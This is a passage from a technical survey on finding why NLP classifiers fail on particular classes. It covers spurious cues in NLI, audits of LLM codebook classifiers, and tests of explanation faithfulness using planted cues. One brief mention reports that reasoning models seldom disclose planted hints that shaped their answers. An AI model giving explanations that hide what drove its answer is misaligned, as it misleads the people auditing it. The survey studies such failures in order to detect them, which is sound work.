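Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that such correlations can arise without any bias. In a toy grammar for restaurant reviews, the verb phrase ("was", "wasn't") and the adjective ("delicious", "disappointing") are both uninformative only if negation appears in exactly half of positive reviews and half of negative ones. Real text will almost never meet that condition. A correlation between "pizza" and praise deserves more suspicion, because replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged. Telling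 the two cases apart requires knowledge of the task that word counts can't provide.

Joshi and colleagues turn this into two measures. A cue is necessary to the extent that changing it would change the label, and sufficient to the extent that adding it would produce the label. A newsgroup header is neither necessary nor sufficient. Negation and overlap are often necessary, since a contradiction usually disappears when "not" is removed, but they aren't sufficient. The usual test for a spurious cue is to change it and check that the prediction stays the same. This suits headers but would penalise a model for handling "not" correctly. For negation, a developer needs texts that contain the cue but have a different label, like those HANS provides for overlap.

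The distinction also affects the repair. Joshi and colleagues found that removing a necessary cue from a model's internal representation significantly hurts performance. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) similarly argues that balancing a dataset too little leaves spurious correlations in place, while balancing it too much discards meaningful signal. Still, some habits plainly come from how the data was made. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation correlates with contradiction in crowdsourced training data but not in text that people produced under more natural conditions.

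### Newer models, newer data

Models trained on MultiNLI still do much better on HANS pairs that are entailed than on pairs that are not. The fine-tuned baseline models in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) predicted entailment for 94.7% of HANS pairs, so they correctly labelled at most about a tenth of those that are not entailed. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT-base reaches 84.6% accuracy on MultiNLI but 9.5% on non-entailed HANS pairs with scattered overlap.

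A common remedy, product-of-experts training, pairs the main model with a second model that sees only the suspected cues, so that the main model gains little by learning them. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses a hypothesis-only model as the second model. *UNMASK* searches for the cues automatically. Using its cues raised the 9.5% to 54.3%, compared with 40.1% for cues found by PMI alone, and lowered the MultiNLI score by about one point. The advantage over PMI is uncertain, because *UNMASK*'s result varied by 19 points across three training runs and the PMI figure comes from a single run.

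Larger models show a milder form of the same pattern. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), LLaMA 3.1 8B, an open language model, averaged 70.6% on HANS in the "Prompt" setting, but scored 98.9% on entailed pairs and 42.3% on non-entailed pairs, a gap of 57 points.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deleted all the nouns from the test pairs, which should make many of them unanswerable. In ANLI, one of its test collections, people wrote the hypotheses to fool a trained model. The table shows how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained after the deletion.

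| Model | MultiNLI accuracy | Advantage kept without nouns | ANLI accuracy | Advantage kept without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 57.7% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 63.6% | 23% |

Some labels remain clear without nouns, so the share should not be zero. But it is much higher on MultiNLI, which suggests that the remaining words there reveal the label or that the models were trained on the test pairs. Deleting the nouns also skewed GPT-4o's answers toward one label. The share of MultiNLI pairs that received its most common label rose from 38% to 65%, which a single accuracy figure would not show. None of the three models is among the strongest of late 2026.

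ANLI has fewer clues for a model that sees only the hypothesis. According to *Adversarial NLI* (2019), RoBERTa trained on ANLI hypotheses alone scored about 42% on the last two of the dataset's three rounds. But RoBERTa scored only 43% when given both sentences, so the low hypothesis-only score partly reflects how hard those rounds are.

The habits remain when language models write the hypotheses. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) trained hypothesis-only classifiers on SNLI and tested them on pairs written by GPT-4. A BERT classifier scored 0.88 on GPT-4's pairs and 0.72 on SNLI's own, so GPT-4 appears to have followed the crowd workers' habits more consistently than the workers did. One giveaway in the generated data was the opening word "There", which Gardner and colleagues had found to be the strongest sign of entailment in SNLI. Language models often copy features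 of the examples in their prompts, so an example in a developer's prompt may leave the same kind of trace as the dogs in SNLI's guidelines.

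## Political events: language models that classify from written definitions

A developer can also use a language model as the classifier. The model receives a text and a codebook, which defines each class and lists what belongs in it, and returns a label. Political scientists now process news reports, speeches and party programmes this way. As with the language models that labelled GoEmotions comments without training on them, developers use the labelled texts only to score the model. A shortage of labelled examples therefore can't explain a weak class, and the model can't have learned a spurious cue from those texts.

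That leaves three possible causes: the model misapplies a clear rule, the codebook lacks the rule, or the reference labels (the human labels that count as correct) depart from the codebook. Each can lower F1 by the same amount, but only the first calls for a better model.

Gaps in a codebook are easy to overlook because human coders fill them with unwritten conventions, which they develop as they train together and discuss hard cases. *When F1 Is Not Enough* gives the example of a codebook on how national leaders claim credit for European Union decisions. After several rounds of training, the original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 (like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance). Independent coders who had only the published codebook, as a language model would, reached about 0.43.

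### Choosing the classes to review

In the same paper, Yuehong Cassandra Tai and Qunhua Li propose an audit that tries to separate the three suspected causes, and apply it to two codebooks. One sorts short news reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve types of event, including a catch-all class, Other. The other, the credit codebook, sorts statements about European Council summits into Credit-claiming, Credit-sharing, Blame-shifting and Descriptive. The classifier was Llama-3.3-70B, an open language model. They diagnosed faults on 573 reports and 172 statements, and kept another 1,045 reports and 321 statements for testing revisions. Both samples contain roughly equal numbers from most classes.

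Two screening rules pick the classes to review. The first nominates the class with the lowest F1 if it is clearly below the second lowest. The second looks at the difference between precision and recall,

$$A_k = P_k - R_k$$

and nominates the class where this is furthest from zero. A positive value means that the model applies the label too rarely, and a negative value that it applies it too often.

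The audit uses a bootstrap to decide what counts as "clearly". It draws a new sample of the same size from the labelled texts, allowing repeats, and recomputes the scores. It does this 5,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as an interval. It nominates a class only if that interval excludes zero.

| Codebook | Measure | Class | Estimate | 95% interval | Nominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
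| Pakistan | Gap between the two lowest F1 scores | Other | 0.194 | 0.010 to 0.367 | yes |
| Pakistan | Precision minus recall | Government attacks on civilians | 0.392 | 0.230 to 0.557 | yes |
| Credit | Gap between the two lowest F1 scores | Credit-sharing | 0.009 | −0.124 to 0.144 | no |
| Credit | Precision minus recall | Descriptive | −0.234 | −0.370 to −0.096 | yes |

The rules keep the list short, but their results depend on the sample. On the held-out reports, the gap between Other and the next class was only about 0.04, so Other would probably not have passed the first rule there. Five more Pakistani classes had intervals for precision minus recall that excluded zero, but the second rule uses only the largest difference.

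The mix of classes also matters, because sampling them equally made the fault in Descriptive visible. Descriptive makes up 29% of the diagnostic sample and 60.5% of the full collection. If the model made errors at the same rates on the full collection, precision for Descriptive would be about 0.84 instead of 0.59. That is close to its recall of 0.82, so the second rule would not have flagged it.

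### Sorting the errors into four kinds

The confusion matrix shows which classes the model predicts for texts in a nominated class. For each large group of errors, a reviewer reads five texts, or up to ten if the cause remains unclear, alongside the codebook entries and each text's reference label and prediction.

| What the reviewer finds | Kind of error | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The codebook clearly supports the reference label | Model error | Record it and leave the codebook alone |
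| The codebook clearly supports the prediction, or similar texts have different reference labels | Reference-label issue | Record it and leave the codebook alone |
| The entries are incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, and clearer wording would settle the case | Codebook defect | Revise the entry |
| Only a new criterion would settle the case | Substantive issue | Leave the decision to experts on the subject |

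An entry qualifies for revision only if the same faulty clause appears in most of the texts reviewed. That can mean three texts out of five, so a lot depends on the reviewer's judgement. Tai and Li then revised one entry at a time and scored each version on the held-out texts, but did not use those scores to guide the wording. Repeatedly rewording an entry until F1 rises can fit the codebook to the labels, including the wrong ones.

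They also worked out roughly how many held-out texts a class needs. Suppose a revision corrects *d* of the class's *n* texts and spoils none. Recall rises by *d*/*n*, with a standard error of about √*d*/*n*, so the gain is about √*d* standard errors. The usual standards (5% significance and 80% power) require a gain of 2.8 standard errors, which takes about eight corrected texts. If a fault affects 8% of a class, testing a revision that fixes it therefore takes about 100 held-out texts from that class.

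### Unexplained killings in Pakistan

Llama correctly classified 21 of the 50 reports in the Other category. It labelled 15 of the remaining 29 as assassination and 6 as terrorism. Its recall for the category was 0.42 and its precision was 0.39, which gives an F1 of 0.40.

The review found two defects. The entry for Other defined the class mostly as events that don't fit elsewhere and gave few positive conditions for using it. The entry for assassination required deliberate targeting, but a later sentence applied the label to any body found with "bullet wounds or other marks of violence". An unexplained killing therefore met the second condition even when nothing suggested that anyone had targeted the victim.

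The first revision redefined Other to cover reports with too little information about the attacker and target to assign another class, and events that fit no other class, such as injuries from unexploded ordnance. The second revision also restricted the sentence about bodies to victims whom the killer had deliberately targeted.

| Class | Diagnostic F1, original | Diagnostic F1, both revisions | Held-out F1, original | Held-out F1, both revisions |
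|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 0.404 | 0.569 | 0.429 | 0.535 |
| Assassination | 0.621 | 0.686 | 0.746 | 0.779 |
| Riot | 0.667 | 0.764 | 0.725 | 0.771 |
| Macro average | 0.720 | 0.753 | 0.731 | 0.734 |

The revision very likely helped with Other on the held-out reports, where the gain has an interval of 0.031 to 0.185. The gain was smaller than on the diagnostic sample, as expected, because the wording was revised to address errors in that sample. Macro F1 hardly changed on the held-out reports, partly because recall for government attacks on civilians fell from 0.33 to 0.26.

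Tai and Li describe the gain for Riot as a spillover because they never edited the entry for Riot. But their new text for Other includes a note that a clash between groups is a riot even if it isn't political. The original text listed five classes to rule out before choosing Other, and Riot wasn't among them. The gain may therefore come from the direct instruction about riots in the entry for Other.

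### Inconsistent labels or an unwritten rule

Government attacks on civilians had a precision of 0.85 but a recall of only 0.46. Llama labelled 24% of these reports as government attacks on armed groups. The review attributed this confusion to the reference labels. Tai and Li print six similar reports about security forces destroying the hideouts or houses of suspected militants. The reference labels class three as attacks on civilians and three as attacks on armed groups, while Llama labelled all six as attacks on armed groups. Tai and Li left the entry unchanged.

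Another possible explanation is that the original coders treated air strikes as combat and demolition as an attack on property, without writing this down. Of the six reports, the three with the armed-group label all mention helicopter gunships. In the three with the civilian label, police or other security forces on the ground appear to have destroyed the buildings. A seventh report, which involves tanks, artillery and a house search, also has the civilian label.

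Results from a trained model give some support to this idea. Halterman and Keith prepared the Pakistani data for language models in *Codebook LLMs* (2024). They also trained Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, on the reference labels. On the same 573 reports, the trained model had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.70 for government attacks on civilians. If the labels were arbitrary, training on them should not have helped this much. The trained model did worse than Llama on Other, where its recall was 0.16.

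Seven reports chosen as illustrations can't show that the coders followed an unwritten rule, but a developer could check by counting the labels on all reports of destroyed houses and hideouts. If the pattern held, the labels would be sound and the codebook would be missing a rule. Relabelling the reports would then erase a distinction that the coders had drawn consistently.

### "Must" and "should" in claims of credit

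Of the 70 statements Llama labelled as Descriptive, 29 belonged to other classes. The review traced these errors to two conflicting passages in the codebook. One lists statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something as descriptive. The other says that credit can be attributed for future actions as well as past ones. A statement that credits a specific government with a future action fits both passages.

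The revision added two sentences, under which a "must" or "should" statement is descriptive only if it credits no specific actor. It is Credit-claiming if it credits the speaker's own government or country, and Credit-sharing if it credits the EU, its institutions or partners.

| Class | Held-out recall, original | Held-out recall, revised | Held-out F1, original | Held-out F1, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
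| Credit-sharing | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.589 | 0.653 |
| Credit-claiming | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.709 | 0.748 |
| Blame-shifting | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.682 | 0.711 |
| Descriptive | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.623 | 0.605 |

Macro F1 rose from 0.651 to 0.679. Only Credit-sharing gained clearly more than chance would produce, and the higher recall for Blame-shifting comes from a single statement.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how the labels will be used. The descriptive class makes up three-fifths of the full collection, so losing eight points of recall there would mislabel nearly 5% of all statements. The gains in the other classes would correct at most 4.3%, so at these rates accuracy on the full collection would fall slightly. A researcher counting credit claims might accept that, but one estimating the overall share of descriptive statements might not.

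Other and Descriptive are catch-all classes, which are hard to define because their contents have little in common. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, found a similar problem in the seventeen categories that online platforms must use when they report moderation decisions to the EU. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to match passages from the platforms' rules with these categories. The catch-all "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions" had a precision of 0.12. Every banned act violates the terms, so this category always applies, and its official subcategories include nudity and age restrictions, which overlap with other categories. Ranucci and colleagues had a single annotator for 75 passages and acknowledge that they can't tell whether the low precision comes from the categories, the model or the annotator.

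### Replacing class names with codes

A language model already associates something with a name like "riot" before it processes the definition. To see how much these associations matter, the audit reruns the model after replacing every class name with a code such as L001 and leaving the definitions unchanged. The effect of the name on class *k* is

$$\Delta_k = F1_k^{\text{name}} - F1_k^{\text{code}}$$

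A positive value means that the name helps the model reproduce the reference labels.

| Class | Names, original codebook | Codes, original codebook | Names, both revisions | Codes, both revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 0.404 | 0.235 | 0.569 | 0.416 |
| Assassination | 0.621 | 0.602 | 0.686 | 0.626 |
| Riot | 0.667 | 0.804 | 0.764 | 0.776 |
| Macro average | 0.720 | 0.689 | 0.753 | 0.715 |

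Replacing the name "Other" with a code lowered that class's F1 by 0.17, presumably because the name gives a model more information about a catch-all class than the vague original definition did. Tai and Li concluded that the name was not misleading and kept it. The revised definitions raised Other's F1 by 0.18 even when codes replaced the names, so the new wording is informative on its own. In the credit codebook, replacing the names changed each class's F1 by at most 0.05.

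Riot, by contrast, scored higher with a code in place of its name, which a developer who tested only the weakest class would have missed. Its score with the code was 0.804 under the original codebook, higher than any it had with the name. Perhaps the word "riot" suggests a political disturbance, whereas the codebook also includes non-political clashes between groups. This would explain why the note about such clashes helped with the name but had no effect with the code.

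Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, made class names and definitions conflict by moving every definition to a different name. If the definition of assassination appears under "riot", a model that follows the codebook should label an assassination as a riot. The table gives average results for Mistral-7B over ten such rearrangements, with 1,000 texts from each collection.

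| Collection | Followed the moved definition | Kept the original label | Chose another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protests in the United States | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% |
| Sentences from party programmes | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% |

(The remaining answers were not valid labels.) Llama-3.3-70B followed the moved definition for 24.5% of 200 Pakistani reports and kept the original label for 45%. These results support a concern that *Codebook LLMs* raised earlier, that a model may ignore detailed definitions and rely on what it learned about the concept in pretraining. However, both models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and the test is harsh, since people would also struggle with a codebook that defined riots as assassinations.

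The audit's revisions still worked because they only moved the boundary of a class whose name continued to fit. Mishra and colleagues ran a much harder test of whether a definition could override a class's name altogether.

Their other experiments suggest that two usual remedies for a weak class can raise a score while leaving a defective definition in place. The defect may then resurface when someone changes the codebook. Training on labelled texts made Mistral-7B keep the original Pakistani labels 29 percentage points more often when the definitions were moved, and follow the definitions no more often than before. Adding the 20 most similar labelled reports to the prompt raised its weighted F1 from 0.548 to 0.774, but a majority vote among those 20 labels achieved 93% of the gain.

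### Errors that several models share

Tai and Li repeated the audit with Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, to check which faults were specific to Llama. For the Pakistani reports, Other was again the weakest class and was most often confused with assassination. Gemma mislabelled nine Other reports as assassination, and all nine were among the fifteen that Llama had mislabelled in the same way. The revisions written for Llama also raised Gemma's held-out F1, from 0.456 to 0.509 for Other and from 0.760 to 0.840 for Riot.

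With the credit codebook, however, the revision about "must" and "should" left Gemma's held-out macro F1 almost unchanged. Gemma's weakest class was Credit-sharing, because it tended to treat jointly claimed credit as credit for the speaker alone. Tai and Li then added a rule that assigns joint credit to Credit-sharing. This raised Gemma's F1 for that class by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029, and Llama's macro F1 by 0.035. The codebook doesn't specify how to recognise a claim of credit, so the models applied different criteria, and the rule that corrected Gemma's tendency overcorrected Llama's.

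Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, measured shared errors more broadly. If *E<sub>a</sub>* and *E<sub>b</sub>* are the sets of texts that models *a* and *b* mislabel, their overlap is

$$J_{ab} = \frac{|E_a \cap E_b|}{|E_a \cup E_b|}$$

Among the five best language-model set-ups, the average overlap in errors between pairs was 0.52 on politicians' tweets labelled civil or uncivil and 0.63 on texts about threats. If the errors were unrelated, the overlaps would be 0.13 and 0.12. An overlap of 0.52 means that two models with 100 errors each would share about 68 of them. Some set-ups used the same model with a different prompt, which inflates the average, but the lowest overlap for any pair on the tweets was still 0.44.

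When language models make the same errors, the fault could come from the texts, the definitions, the labels or the training data that the models largely share. A classifier trained on the reference labels helps to narrow this down. A trained RoBERTa model correctly labelled 182 of the 298 tweets that all five set-ups mislabelled. In the threat data, RoBERTa missed 26% of the "yes" texts, while the best language model missed 54%. The labels in these cases must follow some pattern that RoBERTa learned in training but the prompts did not convey, much as with the destroyed hideouts in Pakistan.

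In the "unclear" class of the threat data, by contrast, RoBERTa correctly labelled only one of the 44 texts that all five set-ups had missed. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera suggest that blurred boundaries limit the scores for this class. But the class has only 120 texts, so RoBERTa may have had too few examples to learn from.

### Product categories that no rule can separate

*From Confusion to Clarity*, which uses a language model to write rules for telling confused classes apart, breaks down the errors that remain after the rules are in place. In one test, the open language model Qwen3-32B sorted 3,880 products from the Indian online shop Flipkart into 351 categories and mislabelled 737 of them.

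| Source of the error | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap in meaning between categories | 230 | 31.2% |
| Inconsistent taxonomy | 153 | 20.8% |
| Correct category missing from the list given to the model | 73 | 9.9% |
| Rare confusions and everything else | 281 | 38.1% |

Most of the taxonomy errors (114) are between "Car Interior & Exterior" and "Car Interior", which the shop lists under different headings. In the overlap group, the pair with the most errors is Western Wear and Fusion Wear. Fusion wear mixes Western and Indian styles by definition, so many garments fit both categories. The rules reduced Western-to-Fusion errors from 112 to 71, and the remaining cases may have no right answer.

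Half of the errors therefore seem to come from the categories, and merging the two car labels would reduce errors more than any improvement to the model. But some of the distinctions counted as "overlap" may be learnable, since a RoBERTa model trained on the shop's labels had a macro F1 of 81.7%, compared with 76.7% for the language model with rules. The breakdown also explains little about the 281 errors in the last group, which is itself a catch-all class.

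### The model's own reasons

Unlike the classifiers in earlier sections, a language model can be asked why it chose a class. The audit's prompt required the model to write two sentences with each label, giving the reason for its choice and the part of the codebook that ruled out the closest alternative. But Tai and Li treat these sentences as supplementary and base the sorting on the text, the codebook and the labels.

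The unexplained killings show why. Llama might justify "assassination" by citing the clause about bullet wounds. That would fit the diagnosis, but Llama could write the same sentence if the word "assassination" alone had determined its choice. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues more generally that a plausible reason is evidence that a model can produce reasons, but that further evidence is needed to show that the reason led to the decision.

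*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises work by Chen and colleagues, who found in 2025 that reasoning models seldom mentioned planted hints, even when the hints had clearly influenced their answers. An explanation with this flaw is especially unhelpful for diagnosing a weak class, because it omits the cue the developer is looking for.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested a kind of explanation that is easier to check. A model labels a film review or a pair of sentences, then edits the text as little as possible to change its own label. The researchers then have the model classify the edited text and record the flip rate, which is the share of edits that do change the label. Averaged over three prompts, the flip rate on film reviews rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model (1 billion parameters) to 89% for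 the largest (70 billion). On sentence pairs, it rose from 20% to 89%.

These rates are encouraging for large models, but an edit that changes the prediction doesn't show which cues the classifier originally used. Changing "dull" to "engaging" throughout a review will flip the prediction of almost any competent sentiment classifier, including one that also relied on the director's name.

Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to list the words behind their label and then edit only those words. These edits matched the words that people had marked as evidence more closely. The researchers conclude that the edits were less faithful, but their figures are mixed, since the flip rate was higher than with the basic prompt in 11 of 20 cases and lower in 9. It fell on both tasks for the three largest Qwen models, so for those models the explanations that matched people's evidence more closely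 were slightly worse guides to behaviour.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, found that a model predicted another model's answers more accurately, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, when it saw that model's explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Beyond a modest level of ability, faithfulness did not improve steadily with model size. The paper notes that in 2025 studies, Siegel and colleagues found that larger models give more faithful explanations, while Matton and colleagues found the reverse.

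Explanations that pass this test can still be a poor guide to a weak class, because they may be informative about most decisions but misleading about one systematic error. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that the same model can give different labels and reasons when it processes the same text twice, which makes any single explanation harder to test. Explanations are more useful for choosing what to check. If the explanations for a group of errors keep citing the same clause, a developer can remove or reword only that clause and see whether the labels change.

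## Models with planted cues: do explanations find a known fault?

An explanation of an ordinary classifier is hard to check because nobody knows exactly which cues the classifier uses. Researchers therefore create a known fault. They alter the training data so that a cue predicts one class, train a model on the altered data, and confirm that the model relies on the cue. Then they test whether an explanation reveals the cue.

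### Planting a cue

The cue has to be easy for the model to learn but hard for people to spot by reading the data. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of planting a cue in film reviews. Earlier researchers had inserted the word "text" into positive sentences and "video" into negative ones, which produced sentences such as "the performances take text the movie to a higher level". Idahl and colleagues instead removed every negative sentence that contained "movie", so all the remaining sentences were genuine. A BERT model trained on them correctly classified only 47.5% of the test sentences containing "movie", so it had evidently learned to associate the word with positive sentences.

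Fewer than 3.3% of the sentences contained the word "movie". Someone who read the explanations of ten randomly chosen sentences would have less than a 29% chance of seeing the cue. Idahl and colleagues point out that many experiments avoid this difficulty by showing people only examples that contain the fault. Starting from the classifier's errors would help only if the test data included negative sentences with "movie".

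### Planted words in text classifiers

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues planted cues in three collections: single sentences from film reviews, full film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or not. They made the cues from invented tokens that did not occur in the original texts. In the simplest version, one token marks each class. In the second, that token determines the class only if another token is also present. In the third, two tokens appear together and whichever comes first determines the class.

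They trained BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. Both correctly classified at least 99.7% of the test texts with planted cues, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, so the cue must have decided the predictions. Accuracy on unaltered texts fell by at most 0.6 points on average, so an ordinary test would not have exposed the fault.

For a cue of *k* tokens, precision is the share of the *k* highest-ranked tokens in the text that belong to the cue. The table shows the average over the three collections. "Gradient size" ranks tokens by the length of their gradient vectors, and "gradient × input" multiplies each token's gradient by its embedding. LIME used 3,000 variants of each text.

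| Model | Method | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gradient size | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| BERT | Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| LSTM | Gradient size | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| LSTM | Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
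| LSTM | LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The best method for BERT is the worst for the LSTM, and methods that score perfectly on single tokens don't do so on pairs. A precision near 0.5 on a pair can mean that a method ranks one token at the top and the other far down. For ordered pairs in the toxicity data, someone who ranked tokens by the size of the LSTM's gradients would have to check the top 13 on average to find both.

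Small settings matter as much as the choice of method. Averaging the numbers in BERT's gradient vector instead of taking its length lowered precision from nearly 1 to about 0.4. Bastings and colleagues say this explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who used averaging, found single planted tokens only 12% to 13% of the time. For integrated gradients on BERT, replacing a baseline of zeros with mask tokens raised precision on single tokens in short sentences from 0.29 to 0.71.

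Gradient size is never negative, so it can't show whether a token counts for or against the class being diagnosed. The experiment covers only two-class problems and one training run per model, and its cues are more reliable than most real ones. Every test text contained a cue that the model used, so the scores measure detection but not false alarms.

### Cues that the user doesn't expect

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines false alarms and users who did not know what to look for. The study used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs rather than text. The planted cues were a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for instance, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

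To confirm that a model relied on a cue, the researchers added the cue to images the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the class tied to the cue. They labeled a model spurious if more than 85% of the images switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class.

The study tested three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution highlights pixels, just as word attribution highlights words. Concept activation measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines in advance. Training-point ranking uses influence functions to list the most influential training images.

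For attributions, they compared images of the explanations with a similarity index on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the figures for integrated gradients with the hospital tag:

| Explanation | Compared with | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model, tagged image | a map marking only the tag | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Normal model, tagged image | a map marking only the tag | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
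| Spurious model, untagged image | normal model, untagged image | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

The first row shows that attributions can highlight a visible cue when the image contains it. The second row shows a false alarm, in which the normal model's explanation also highlights a tag that the model ignores. For dogs, the difference between the two models is only 0.02. Plain gradients did even worse, with 0.71 for the spurious model and 0.76 for the normal one.

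The third row represents a user who has no tagged images to inspect. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that such a user would not learn of the fault from these methods. However, a similarity of 0.35 means the two models' explanations look quite different. To interpret this number, we would also need to know how much the explanations of two normal models differ.

None of the attribution methods reliably showed that a model relied on the blurred background. Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those cues specifically, and it was less prone to false alarms, but it also had difficulty detecting blur. Word overlap between two sentences is a comparable cue in text.

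Their user study gives more direct evidence. Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some knew the classifier might rely on a spurious cue.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
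| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Pixel attributions | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the median rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3, which is neutral. Only participants who had both a warning and concept activation rejected it. Participants shown influential images gave both models the same median rating, so those explanations made them more doubtful without helping them find the faulty model.

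### A trained classifier in place of the user

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a more favourable result by replacing the user with a second classifier. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to predict which kind had produced them. The score is its accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models, where guessing would give 0.5.

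| Images | Explanation | Square as cue | Stripe as cue | Noise as cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes | Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Flat shapes | Influential examples | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Flat shapes | Concepts | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 3D shapes | Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 3D shapes | Influential examples | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 3D shapes | Concepts | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

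All the scores are above 0.5. For the 3D shapes, attributions identified faulty models at least 98% of the time even on images that lacked the cue and belonged to an unrelated class, where a person would see nothing odd.

Cardozo and colleagues also question the earlier similarity measures. The measure of how well an explanation marks a known cue was 0.97 when they replaced the heatmaps with pure noise, compared with 1.00 for a perfect heatmap. Their own score was 0.51 for noise and 0.82 for the perfect heatmap, which can't identify the model when an image comes from another class and lacks the cue.

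Cardozo and colleagues show that explanations contain traces of a spurious cue, but Adebayo and colleagues show that people seldom recognise those traces. The second classifier also had an advantage that no user has, because it had learned from labelled explanations of 140 models, half of which had this cue. A developer with one text classifier and an unknown fault is like the unwarned participants. The images were also simple computer drawings, which vary far less than X-rays or customer messages.

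### Distractor words and natural cues

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested for false alarms in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*. They added a distractor, such as the word "peach", to test texts in a way that matched the model's output. The word was not part of the training signal, so a faithful explanation should ignore it. They report that LIME and SHAP tend to give such distractors importance, in tables and images as well as text. Their remedy checks whether attributions stay stable under small changes that leave the prediction the same. It reduced their measure of the problem by only 1.8% on average.

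For text, this test has a weakness. LIME explains one text at a time, so it can't detect a correlation between "peach" and the predictions across a collection. If it highlights "peach", either the estimate is noisy or the word affects the output, in which case the explanation is correct. A word can affect the output even if it never appeared in the training data. Deleting "peach" and rerunning the model would show whether it does here.

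*UNMASK* searched for natural cues and tested whether models used them by rewording texts to remove each cue while keeping the meaning. Of ten cues that predicted a label in MultiNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. RoBERTa was not affected by the contradiction cues that BERT used, so two models trained on the same data can have different faults in the same class. In sentiment data, the rewording test found no cue that the models relied on, so the statistical link and the first screening were not enough to show that a model used a cue.

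### When few classes have a spurious cue

Even if a method finds most real cues, most of the classes it flags can be sound when real cues are rare. Suppose 5 of a classifier's 50 classes depend on a spurious cue, and explanations lead a developer to suspect about 80% of those classes (the detection rate) and about 30% of the others (the false-alarm rate). On average, the developer will suspect 4 of the 5 faulty classes and 13.5 of the 45 sound ones, so only 4 of 17.5 suspicions, or 23%, will be correct.

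In general, if *π* is the share of classes with a spurious cue, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that a suspicion is correct is

$$P(\text{cue} \mid \text{suspicion}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

With *d* fixed at 0.8, this gives:

| Share of classes with a spurious cue | *f* = 0.30 | *f* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 25% |
| 10% | 23% | 64% |
| 50% | 73% | 94% |

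The rates are invented, because none of these experiments measured both the detection rate *d* and the false-alarm rate *f* for text classes. Lowering *f* from 0.30 to 0.05 helps far more than perfect detection would. If a tenth of the classes are faulty and *f* stays at 0.30, raising *d* to 1 only increases the share of flagged classes that are faulty from 23% to 27%.

The bottom row applies when a developer has a good reason to suspect a class before looking at any explanation. A low F1 alone may not be one, because spurious cues often raise a class's score, as the message headers did for Christianity. A second explanation method adds less evidence than it seems to, because both methods explain the same model and may highlight the same irrelevant word.

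### Faithfulness from class to class

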